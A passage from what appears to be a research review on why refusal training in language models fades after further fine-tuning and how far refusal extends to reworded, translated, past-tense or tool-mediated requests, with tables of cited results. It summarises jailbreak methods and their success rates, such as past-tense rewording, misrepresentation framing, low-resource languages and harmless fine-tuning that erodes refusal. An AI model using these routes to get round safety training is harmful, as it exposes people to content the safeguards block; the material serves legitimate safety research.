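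LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Training on 100 examples with LoRA did not damage refusal, so the loss depends on how training changes the weights as well as on the data. When all of Llama's weights were trained on 100 examples, it lost nearly a third of its MMLU score above the 25% expected from guessing, and a much larger share of its refusals. LoRA training on harmless data can still weaken refusal, as the 5,000-example results show. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports a substantial loss of refusal after LoRA training on math problems, though a smaller one than after training on harmful data.

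Extra safety training beforehand gave little protection. Guo and colleagues trained copies of both models on 256 or about 10,000 more safety examples, until the copies gave no unsafe replies to the test requests. After further training on 100 harmless examples, the Llama copies gave unsafe replies to 85.7% and 59.6% of the requests, respectively, and the Qwen copies to 72.4% and 67.5%.

Perhaps any behavior that a model learns late and from little data fades this way. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the models on science questions and then on the same 100 harmless examples. Llama's accuracy on the questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4%, and Qwen's from 96.1% to 91.4%. But the models had scored 92.6% and 94.1% before being fine-tuned on the questions, so the skill came mostly from earlier training. The comparison therefore shows that refusal fades faster than established knowledge,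 but it is only weak evidence about other behaviors learned late.

### Training as compression

The best-known theory of why alignment fades blames the small size of the safety data. It starts from the fact that a model that predicts text well can also compress it. A standard method of compression spends about −log₂ *p* bits on a token to which the model gives probability *p*, so a token with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,024 costs 10. Training lowers the average of −log *p*, which shortens the code. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, therefore treat a model as a single compressor for three datasets: the pretraining data *D*₁, the much smaller safety data *D*₂, and the even smaller data from later fine-tuning, *D*₃. Their compressor gives each possible reply its average frequency in the combined data:

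*p*(reply) = (|*D*₁|*p*₁ + |*D*₂|*p*₂ + |*D*₃|*p*₃) / (|*D*₁| + |*D*₂| + |*D*₃|)

Here |*D*| is the size of a dataset and *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the reply's frequencies in each. The theorem concerns what happens to the first two datasets as the third grows:

change in fit to *D*₂ ≈ constant × *k* × change in fit to *D*₁, where *k* = |*D*₁| / |*D*₂|

Suppose pretraining used 1 trillion tokens and safety training used 100 million, so *k* is 10,000, and take the constant to be 1. If later fine-tuning raises the model's loss on its pretraining data by 0.0001 bits per token, it raises the loss on the safety data by about 1 bit per token, which halves the probability of each token in a refusal. With ten times as much safety data, the loss would rise by 0.1 bits per token and the probability would fall by only 7%. Ji and colleagues call the tendency to return to pretrained behavior elasticity,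 and compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, in which the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

The theorem is about the volume of data. It would apply equally to a model that memorized every safety example and to one that learned a general rule from them, so evidence for elasticity isn't evidence that safety behaviors are memorized exceptions.

The theorem's assumptions are also far from how chat models work. It requires the reply frequencies in every dataset to follow the same heavy-tailed curve, a Pareto distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as the main limitation of their theory. Refusals tend to repeat a few stock phrases, so they are unlikely to have the same distribution as web text. The theorem also treats the datasets as independent, so that knowing a reply's frequency in one doesn't help predict its frequency in another, although pretraining text contains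 some refusals and all three datasets share a language. Finally, the theorem's idealized compressor fits all the data together, while a real model trains on one dataset after another. A real model can also learn to answer a request for bomb instructions differently from a request for a cake recipe, so fitting one dataset need not make it fit another worse.

The proof also has a gap. For the pretraining data, it subtracts two quantities of about 1/*k* to get an answer of about 1/*k*², but an earlier approximation has already dropped a term of that size. With the term restored, the factor of *k* remains but the direction changes. The compressor gets very slightly worse at *D*₁ and better at *D*₂, by *k* times as much, because *D*₁ makes up most of the mixture and any unrelated data dilutes it. A small example confirms this. Suppose *k* is 100 and each dataset independently gives half of the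 possible replies 0.5 times the average frequency and the other half 1.5 times. Adding a third dataset a tenth the size of *D*₂ then lowers the average log-probability of *D*₁ by about 0.000003 and raises that of *D*₂ by about 0.0003. So the theorem doesn't establish that further training undoes safety training, and the case for elasticity rests on experiments.

### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions, one of which was resistance, meaning that a model moves back toward its pretrained behavior more easily than it moves away. They saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning and collected replies from each. Then they trained later versions on the replies of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the replies of later ones. Training later versions on earlier replies gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. Some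 of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different texts, and the earlier versions' replies may have been easier to predict.

Rebound means that the further a model has been trained away from its pretrained behavior, the faster it returns to that behavior when trained again. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe replies and then on a smaller number of unsafe ones. The models trained on the most safe replies started with the highest safety scores, but their scores fell fastest and ended up lowest. In all the models, scores fell quickly at first and then leveled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

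The result for pretraining data fits the theorem, since more pretraining raises the size ratio *k*. But the result for safety data conflicts with it, because more safe replies lower *k* and should have made the models stay safe longer. Ji and colleagues attribute the fast fall in safety to the models being further from their pretrained behavior, which is reasonable but is a different cause from the one in the theorem. When the new data directly teaches the opposite behavior, a return to pretrained behavior is also hard to distinguish from ordinary learning.

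### Which harmless examples do the damage?

Harmless data allows a cleaner test because it doesn't teach the model to comply with harmful requests. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* tests whether some harmless examples push a model back toward pretraining more than others. For each of 15,000 instruction examples, the researchers computed the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the example would change the chat model's weights. They then fine-tuned the model on 3,000 examples chosen in different ways.

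| Training examples | Unsafe replies, Qwen2.5 7B | Unsafe replies, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Gradients near the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |

The models trained on the examples with the largest gradients ended up closest to the pretrained model's predictions and furthest from the original chat model's. Many of these examples were classification or short-answer questions that the dataset answers in a word or two, where a chat model would write several sentences. The damage therefore seems to come partly from a mismatch in format unrelated to harm.

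Smaller updates are only part of the explanation. After training on four tasks in a row, Qwen2.5 averaged 36.7% unsafe replies. Capping the size of each update lowered this only to 31.2%, while choosing examples near the median lowered it to 10.2%. Large gradients also pointed from the chat model back toward the pretrained one more than middling gradients did, but only in some weights of the last layer, and the correlations were modest (0.18 to 0.41).

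Choosing training examples carefully reduces the loss of refusal but doesn't prevent it. Guo and colleagues used an earlier method to pick 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. After training on them, Llama still gave unsafe replies to 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples. They conclude that conflict with particular examples makes the loss worse but isn't necessary for it. Their measure of conflict used the gradient's direction rather than its size, so the two results are compatible.

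### Narrow safety data fades faster

Elasticity predicts that any small, recent change will fade, whether or not it makes a model safer. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that both kinds of change fade. Models they had fine-tuned to be safe quickly lost that safety after training on unsafe replies, and models they had fine-tuned into broad misbehavior returned to normal after a few training steps on harmless data.

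But the original training left a trace that no longer showed in the models' behavior. In a third stage, the researchers repeated that training on models whose scores had returned to the pretrained level. The longer a model had trained the first time, the faster it relearned. A pull toward pretraining can't explain this by itself.

Huang and colleagues also derived a reason why some safety training should fade faster. They split the change in a model's safety into a part that depends on the new data and a part that depends on the model's current replies. In the simplest version of their formula, the second part is proportional to

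pull = −*S* × *N*₊ + (1 − *S*) × *N*₋

*S* is the probability of a safe reply, *N*₊ is the probability that two safe replies have the same next token, and *N*₋ is the corresponding probability for two unsafe replies. A negative pull makes the model less safe. For a model with *S* = 0.9 and *N*₋ = 0.1, the pull is −0.89 if all safe replies use the same next token (*N*₊ = 1), but only −0.08 if they spread evenly over ten tokens (*N*₊ = 0.1).

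To test this, Huang and colleagues built four safety datasets, ranging from one fixed template to replies in many styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost safety faster, even when compared at the same level of safety. This held whether the later data was unsafe or ordinary Alpaca instructions. The researchers couldn't measure the forces in models of this size, so the experiment supports the direction of the prediction but not the details of the formula. Still, the four datasets differed in variety, and the original form of elasticity can't account for such an effect because it includes only data volume.

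### One sentence for a thousand requests

Standard refusals use a very narrow range of wording. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave two chat models 1,000 normal and 1,000 harmful instructions and compared the first five words of the replies. The most common opening accounted for about 1% of replies to normal instructions and over 20% of replies to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B's replies to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

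The researchers propose that such refusals are "outlier modes", replies that the original model would rarely produce and that barely depend on the request. To test how a model learns them, they fine-tuned it on a mix of harmful and harmless instructions. They paired every harmful instruction with the same refusal in one version, with the same fluent but unrelated sentence in another, and with a safe reply written for that request in a third. In the first two versions, the model learned the fixed reply almost perfectly within about 100 steps, and it also gave that reply to harmful instructions it hadn't trained on.

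The result for new instructions bears most directly on memorization. If the model had stored each harmful instruction as a separate exception, we would not expect it to give the fixed sentence in response to new ones. It learned to give one specific response to a broad class of instructions, and that response could just as well have been nonsense. But the new instructions came from the same dataset, so the trigger may have been their style or typical topics rather than harm.

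The request-specific replies never reached the same overlap with their targets. A good reply of this kind can be worded in many ways, so exact match is the wrong standard, and the lower overlap is not evidence of slower learning.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the output layer's gradients from each kind of reply, using the same starting model and the same four harmful prompts. The output layer turns the model's internal state into scores for the next token. The last column gives each gradient's cosine similarity with the gradient from the fixed refusal, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

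| Reply | Loss | Gradient size | Similarity to fixed refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.56 | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.37 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.22 | 0.23 |
| Request-specific reply | 1.23 | 7.34 | −0.05 |

Training a model to give a fixed refusal changes it about as much as training it to give an arbitrary sentence, and eight times as much as training it to give a request-specific reply. If the losses are averages per token, the model gave a typical refusal token a probability of about 0.1%, compared with 29% for a token in a request-specific reply. Pretrained models sometimes refuse in their own words, so it is this exact wording that is unfamiliar to them, rather than refusal itself. The comparison used only four prompts, and the replies differed in length as well as content.

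### Training on replies that fit the request

If narrow responses fade, more natural ones should last longer. In their method, Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets (NEST), Zhang and colleagues ask a chat model to analyze why a request is harmful and respond accordingly, then use these replies as safety data for a pretrained model. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned three pretrained models on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions, then on another 10,000 harmless ones. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies on AdvBench before and after this last stage.

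| Model | Fixed refusals | A chat model's usual replies | NEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 → 74.8 | 46.5 → 63.8 | 28.8 → 58.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9 → 86.5 | 18.3 → 73.2 | 10.5 → 70.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9 → 79.8 | 37.7 → 68.7 | 35.1 → 60.6 |

NEST gave the safest model in every row, both before and after the further training. For Qwen2.5-7B, 58.73% of replies were harmful after the further training, against 74.83% with fixed refusals. But Qwen's harmful replies rose by 30 points with NEST and by 26 with fixed refusals, so NEST made this model safer at the start and did not slow the loss of safety. It did slow the loss in Llama-3-8B, where the rise was 26 points instead of 38, and very slightly in Mistral. Llama also kept more of its refusals with NEST when the later training used math problems. Its refusal rate fell from 67.7% to 34.2% with NEST and from 60.6% to 16.2% with fixed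 refusals.

The gains don't seem to come from refusing everything. The Llama model trained with NEST refused 9.6% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 9.2% for the one trained on fixed refusals.

The researchers measure a reply's naturalness by its perplexity under the original model, which is low when that model finds the reply likely. Within each combination of model and dataset, safety training with lower perplexity tended to last better, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.67, but the correlation dropped to 0.28 when they pooled all the settings. They add that lowering perplexity below about 3 brings no proportional benefit, and that perplexity predicts forgetting but may not cause it, because the replies' length, variety and connection to the request all changed together.

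A smaller experiment separates these a little better. The researchers sampled 50 replies per prompt from one model, chose among the safe ones, and trained the model to prefer the chosen replies. When they chose the least natural safe replies, 12.9% of the model's replies were harmful at first and 65.8% were harmful after further training. When they chose the most natural ones, the figures were 14.8% and 58.6%. The model trained on the most natural replies ended up safer despite starting slightly less safe, so here the difference arose during the later training.

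### Why safety training concentrates on the first words

A narrow refusal is also shallow, meaning that it depends mostly on the first few tokens of the reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training changes a model's predictions mainly for those tokens, and that later predictions stay close to the pretrained model's. If further fine-tuning shifts those early predictions, little else in the model makes a refusal likely.

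Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain this by how language models continue text. Once a reply has begun "I'm sorry, but I", even a pretrained model can guess how it goes on. Training has little to teach about words that the model already predicts. For a token with probability *p*, the loss is −log *p*, and its gradient with respect to that token's score is

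gradient = *p* − 1

If the pretrained model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, the gradient is −0.98. A later word with a probability of 0.95 has a gradient of −0.05, so training pushes it about a twentieth as hard. Lyu and colleagues prove that when all later words are nearly certain, their gradients stay small over many training steps and the model's predictions at those positions hardly change.

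The measurements support a weaker version of the claim. On 256 harmful instructions, two pretrained models became much more confident after the first few tokens of a refusal, but the probabilities leveled off at around 0.5 rather than near 1. At 0.5 the push is still half its maximum, and a refusal has many more later words than opening ones, so the effects could add up. The theorem also limits the total size of all the updates, and that limit alone helps guarantee that later predictions change little. The account gives a good reason why the opening gets the strongest push per word, but it doesn't show that the rest gets almost none.

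Safety training doesn't have to be this shallow. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a method that presents the training data in stages suppressed unsafe replies about three times as strongly overall as the standard method did. The difference was nearly as large between the 20th and 100th tokens.

However, depth alone may not make refusal last. Zhang and colleagues also trained models to return to a fixed refusal after an unsafe opening, as Qi and colleagues had proposed. After further harmless training, these models gave harmful replies 76%, 85% and 82% of the time, compared with 75%, 87% and 80% for models trained on ordinary fixed refusals.

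### Models still represent harm after they stop refusing

A model that stops refusing may have lost the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still have that ability but no longer act on it. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) studied three models whose refusals had almost disappeared after fine-tuning on harmful examples. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate harmful from harmless requests using the models' internal activity. Given one random request of each kind, a probe on the late layers ranked the harmful one higher more than 97% of the time. Yet the same models complied with at least 96% of harmful requests in a standard test.

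Tian and colleagues trained a new probe for each model, so the result shows that the information is still there, but not that the model still uses it in the same way. A probe can also separate harmful from harmless prompts by something other than harmfulness. Zhang and colleagues' probes reached about 99.7% accuracy before and after safety training, but the two kinds of prompts came from different datasets, so the probes may have picked up differences in phrasing.

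Guo and colleagues provide more direct evidence about the refusal response itself. They measured, layer by layer, how a model scored possible first words of its response. After harmless fine-tuning, the scores of refusal words still rose through the layers, but the scores of compliant words rose earlier and higher. Copying the final layer's activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original margin in favor of refusing. A large recovery was expected, because the final layer's activity almost entirely determines the first word's scores.

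Supplying the opening words of a refusal tests the same idea through behavior. When Guo and colleagues began each reply of a weakened Llama with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", unsafe replies fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the copy trained with about 10,000 extra safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the copy trained with 256. The first copy could still complete a refusal but had mainly lost the tendency to start one. The second was also less able to complete one. Training on harmful data can do even more damage. One of Tian and colleagues' models gave refusal an initial probability above 90% on 32 requests, but still produced harmful content for 22 of them.

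A model's ability to recognize harm may even grow during a harmful reply, since *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that its internal signal of harm becomes clearer as the reply continues. The signal is hard to detect in the reply's own words but easy to detect when the researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn.

Refusal also comes back quickly. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, ten safety examples were enough to bring unsafe replies back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000 harmless examples. Like the pruned models that regained refusals after brief retraining, these models can't have relearned a separate refusal for every kind of harmful request. They may have regained only a tendency to begin with an apology. Guo and colleagues found that the repaired models still did well on multiple-choice tests, which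 don't measure over-refusal.

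## Does refusal extend to reworded and unfamiliar requests?

If safety training links refusal to a concept of harm that the model already has, the model should also refuse harmful requests unlike any in the training data. It often doesn't, but that doesn't mean it memorized the cases it does refuse, because a general rule can have a limited scope. Someone who can add *-ed* to a made-up English verb like *bink* has learned a general rule, even if they can't form the past tense of Polish verbs.

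Measuring how refusal declines as requests get further from the training data is more informative than finding a single failure. If the model learned a rule with limited scope, it should refuse reliably up to some boundary and then fail on a whole class of requests, and training on a few examples from that class should fix most of those failures. If the model memorized its refusals, each added example should fix only failures on requests very similar to it.

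Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed in *Jailbroken* (2023) that refusal has limited scope because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model therefore learns to follow instructions in languages, codes and styles in which it has seen no refusals. They call this mismatched generalization, because the ability to answer extends to more kinds of text than the tendency to refuse. They distinguish it from competing objectives, where a prompt creates a conflict between the model's training to be helpful and its training to be safe.

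A simple formula shows what the mismatch predicts. If *c* is the chance that a model is able to answer requests in a given form, and *r* is the chance that it refuses the ones it could answer, then

rate of harmful answers = *c* × (1 − *r*)

Suppose a model is able to answer 95% of harmful requests in plain English but refuses 90% of those, so it gives harmful answers to 9.5% of the requests. In a less common language, it might be able to answer 80% but refuse only half of those, which raises the rate to 40%. In a cipher, it might be able to answer only 5%, so the rate could not exceed 5% even if it never refused. Harmful answers should therefore be most common for moderately unfamiliar requests, which the model still understands but refuses less often.

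### Small changes in wording

Ordinary paraphrasing has little effect on refusal. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested seven open models on harmful requests in dozens of languages, with two paraphrases of each request. The models gave harmful answers to paraphrases of the short, direct requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, no more often than to the main versions. On a second set, which uses adversarial framing, paraphrasing increased the rate of harmful answers in all seven models, but by at most 3.7 percentage points.

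Larger changes to a request have larger effects on refusal. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), which Kaya used to compare compressed models, has 440 unsafe instructions, ten for each of 44 kinds of harm. Xie, Qi and colleagues rewrote each instruction in 20 ways and gave the original and rewritten versions to eight models at full precision. The first column of numbers shows the percentage of original instructions for which each model gave substantial help, and the other columns show the change from that figure, in percentage points, when the instructions were rewritten.

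| Model | Original | Misspelled | As a question | Technical terms | Misrepresentation | French | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | 0 | −1 | +15 | +64 | +5 | +22 |
| Gemma 7B | 18 | +12 | −1 | +17 | +66 | +8 | +56 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22 | +8 | +2 | +10 | +29 | +5 | +33 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | +5 | +2 | +19 | +65 | +2 | +1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | +1 | −1 | +10 | +45 | +8 | +34 |
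| Vicuna 7B | 35 | −2 | −8 | +13 | +42 | +7 | −22 |
| Mistral 7B | 67 | +2 | −13 | +16 | +22 | +7 | −49 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68 | +1 | −11 | +8 | +23 | −1 | −41 |

Misspelling a request or turning it into a question rarely had much effect on refusal, which is hard to explain if models refuse by matching stored wordings. Misrepresentation, one of five persuasion techniques in the test, had a far larger effect. It changes the wording but also adds a reason to comply, so it may work through competing objectives as well as distance from the training examples.

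The Tamil results fit the formula. Vicuna, Mistral and OpenChat helped less in Tamil because they struggle with the language, and Xie and colleagues count an answer that doesn't resolve the request as a refusal. GPT-3.5, Gemma and the Llama models could work in Tamil but refused much less in it than in English. GPT-4o refused about equally in both. Coded text produced a similar split. Seven of the models helped less with all four codes. Only GPT-4o understood two of the codes well enough to help more, by 12 and 16 points.

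### Requests in the past tense

The best-known failure comes from a seemingly trivial change: rewording a harmful request as a question about the past. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had a language model reword 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench this way. They tried up to 20 rewordings of each request and counted the attack as successful if GPT-4 judged at least one answer harmful. They then repeated the test with the future tense.

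| Model | Direct request | Past tense, 20 attempts | Future tense, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

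Allowing 20 attempts inflates the contrast with direct requests. With a single attempt, GPT-4o's rate was 57%, still far above the 1% for direct requests. Its refusal was also much more robust for some requests than for others. If every attempt had a 57% chance of success, all 100 requests would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in 20 attempts, but GPT-4o never gave a harmful answer to 12 of them. Across models, refusal held up best for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that such requests contain more telltale words.

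The rates also depend on the judge. With a stricter judge based on Llama 3 70B, they were 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some answers were of little use to an attacker, especially those from the o1 models, which reason before they reply and often gave only generic information. A question about the past can also have an innocent purpose, so a model that answers it may be applying a rule about intent too generously.

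The repair experiment is better evidence about memorization than the failures are. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with the same one-sentence refusal. They mixed different amounts of ordinary conversation into the training data to limit over-refusal, then tested the model on the other 50 requests.

| Refusals as a share of the fine-tuning data | Harmful answers, past tense | Borderline harmless requests refused |
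|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples restored refusal for past-tense requests that weren't in the fine-tuning data. If the model had to memorize each past-tense refusal separately, those 50 requests should have stayed about as vulnerable as before. Some of the improvement came from refusing more in general, but that can't explain the result when refusals made up 2% of the data. Harmful answers fell by 50 points in that mix, while refusals of harmless requests rose by only 3. Every mix had the same number of refusals, so the improvement was smaller at 2% because they were diluted with about 19,300 ordinary conversations, compared with about 7,500 at 5%. The experiment doesn't show whether the improvement extended to the future tense, which would have tested whether the model learned to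 ignore tense altogether.

### Wording still matters for newer models

Results for newer models are harder to compare with these because refusal has changed. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 97 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, without changing the tense. The models wrote refusals to between 70% and 96% of them. Providers' filters also stop some requests before the model can reply. An answer that isn't a refusal may also be safe. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained to give safe completions, was safer than o3 in every category of harm tested, and more helpful.

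Wording still had large effects in a test of eight models on requests for help with scientific misconduct. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) reports refusal rates before and after controlled edits to 116 requests:

- Asking whether the action is acceptable, instead of asking for help with it, raised refusal from 52% to 88%.
- Stating the facts that the requester wanted to conceal raised it from 49% to 65%.
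- Stating the requester's motive raised it from 55% to 63%.

The first edit changes the task, because a model asked whether an action is acceptable can refuse simply by disapproving. But the results suggest that the models often helped with actions they would have condemned if asked. Bianchi and colleagues found the same gap between opinions and instructions in 2023. The other two edits made the misconduct more explicit, so they should make a model that judges harm refuse more often.

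### Training on many forms of the same request

Developers can try to extend refusal to reworded requests by training on harmful requests disguised as, for example, role-play. But if only harmful requests appear in disguise, the model may learn to refuse any request in that disguise. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, put 250 harmful and 500 harmless requests into the same seven forms, so that the form no longer indicated the right response. They also trained the model to restate the request plainly before answering or refusing it.

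One version of their method keeps all the forms of a request in a group and trains the model to treat them alike. For each form *i*, it computes a margin *s*ᵢ, the score of the strongest refusal word minus the score of the strongest answering word. It then adds two penalties for a sample of *K* forms with average margin *s̄*:

inconsistency = (1/*K*) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)²

wrong direction = max(0, *m* − *s̄*) for a harmful request, or max(0, *m* + *s̄*) for a harmless one

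Here *m* is the target margin. Suppose three forms of a harmful request have margins of 6, 5 and −2, so the model would answer the third. The average is 3 and the inconsistency is about 12.7. With *m* = 5, the second penalty is 2. Training lowers both penalties by raising the third form's margin.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first column of numbers is the average refusal rate on five kinds of reworded SORRY-Bench requests, and the second is the refusal rate on harmless requests chosen to provoke over-refusal.

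| Training | Reworded harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1% | 25.7% |
| Harmful examples only | 38.7% | 65.6% |
| Plain harmless examples added | 40.8% | 72.7% |
| Harmless examples in the same forms | 43.6% | 76.0% |
| Plain harmless examples, request restated | 47.5% | 52.9% |
| Same forms, request restated | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| Same forms, request restated, then a second stage of training | 63.7% | 56.0% |
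| Grouped by request, with both penalties | 46.7% | 17.4% |

The first five kinds of training all produced about 99% refusal on HarmBench's direct requests, so they differed only on reworded ones. Mixing the forms and restating the request worked much better together than separately.

Wu and colleagues also tested 15 kinds of attack that were absent from training. The average success rate across Qwen, Llama and Mistral models fell from 47.2% to 9.7% with two-stage training and to 12.4% with grouping. With grouping, Qwen's rate fell from 48.3% to 16.8% even though the model refused fewer harmless requests than before, so general caution can't explain the improvement. The training carried over to new kinds of attack, possibly because the models learned to turn each disguised request back into a plain one, which they could already refuse.

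### Other languages

Earlier work had found that safety training in English carried over to other languages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion contrasted this with tense, suggesting that a model represents the same idea similarly in different languages but represents the past and present tenses differently. More recent evidence shows that transfer between languages is uneven.

Neuwinger and colleagues translated 200 HarmBench requests from English into 59 languages. Olmo 3.1 32B gave no harmful answers in English but gave them to 13.7% of the translated requests. Qwen3.5-27B's rate was at or below 0.5% in both cases. Llama 3.3 70B's rate fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% in translation. A simple weakening of refusal with distance from English can't explain the Llama result, although weaker answers in some languages might.

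The researchers also replaced generic details in the translated requests with local ones, such as a real group or event from the country concerned, and kept the rest of the wording fixed. Both versions produced harmful answers about equally often, but fewer than half of the requests that got a harmful answer in either version got one in both. We would expect this pattern if the models had memorized names and topics, but small margins between refusing and complying would produce it too.

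Languages left out of training provide a cleaner test. Neuwinger and colleagues built about 208,000 refusal examples in 44 languages from 2,000 English requests and mixed them with harmless requests and general instructions. They fine-tuned three models on this mixture, then trained them further to prefer good responses over bad ones. They tested the models on HarmBench requests, including in 16 languages that had no examples in the new training data. The table gives percentages before and after training.

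| Model | Harmful answers, trained languages | Harmful answers, left-out languages | Harmless requests refused, other than in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2 → 1.1 | 11.0 → 2.3 | 10.3 → 6.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3 → 2.8 | 15.1 → 3.3 | 2.7 → 19.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 → 2.0 | 16.0 → 2.1 | 4.5 → 5.3 |

Refusal improved nearly as much in the 16 left-out languages as in the trained ones. Olmo also refused far more harmless requests, so some of its gain is general caution, but Apertus refused fewer and Llama barely changed. If the models had only memorized refusals separately for each language, refusal would not have improved in the left-out languages. However, the models may have seen some safety examples in those languages during their original training, and this training used 208,000 examples, far more than the few hundred needed to teach models to refuse harmful requests in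 the past tense.

Training on English alone seems to work less well. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) compares Llama models trained on refusals in English, in widely used languages, or in a balanced set of languages. Neuwinger and colleagues describe the transfer from English in that work as uneven.

Models often still recognize harm in languages where they fail to refuse. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that models refuse harmful requests less often in languages with less training data, even though their internal activity still separates harmful requests from harmless ones. This separation persisted even in some languages where models refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful requests. It was weaker there than in widely used languages, so it may have been too weak to trigger refusal.

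### Kinds of harm left out of training

Refusal rates vary widely between kinds of harm, often because developers want them to. Xie and colleagues tested 56 models on the original SORRY-Bench instructions. On average, the models gave substantial help with only 9–11% of requests in the three most refused categories, which were harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes. Most models readily gave legal advice, while Gemini 1.5 Flash refused every request for it. GPT-4o mostly answered questions about adult topics that earlier GPT models had refused, in line with a policy OpenAI published in 2024. A low refusal rate in one category therefore doesn't show that the model lacked training examples from that category.

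To test for a general rule, researchers have to train a model on one kind of harm and test it on another. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for models that can locate things in images. When the safety data covered only direct harm, the model refused 73.4% of test requests to locate something based on a biased assumption. When the data covered only bias, the model refused 78.5% of directly harmful requests in one test set but only 25.6% in another. Neither version matched a model trained on both.

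A list of memorized cases would not produce even this partial transfer, and a rule that covered all harm equally well would produce more. Requests involving the two kinds of harm may also share features, such as the way people ask to locate something.

*SafeSwitch* (2025) describes a similar test with text, using an added component that steers a model toward refusal. The component made the model safer on a benchmark not used in training. Training on SORRY-Bench transferred better than training on TrustLLM, probably because SORRY-Bench covers more kinds of harm. But the two benchmarks overlap, so some kinds of harm in the test may also have appeared in training.

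*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) avoids this overlap with a stricter design. The researchers classified every harmful request by category, removed all examples of the test category from the other data, and checked the result by hand. They used this split to prune weights involved in producing harmful content, and concluded that different kinds of harm share a mechanism. This result is about harmful answers, and refusals might not share a mechanism in the same way, but the same split could be used to test refusal training.

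In the image experiments, how far refusal extended depended on the form of the response as well as the kind of harm. Training a model to refuse harmful questions about images barely changed how often it refused harmful location requests. Training it to refuse location requests improved refusal of both, but the model then refused 55% of the harmless questions in one test.

### From answers to actions

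AI agents act through tools, such as functions that send a payment or retrieve a medical record. To refuse, an agent has to avoid making a harmful call, which is a different output from an apology. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on harmful tasks from the agent benchmark AgentHarm. They kept the task the same and changed the setting step by step. The table gives refusal rates.

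| Model | Ordinary chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools visible, told to reply in words | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
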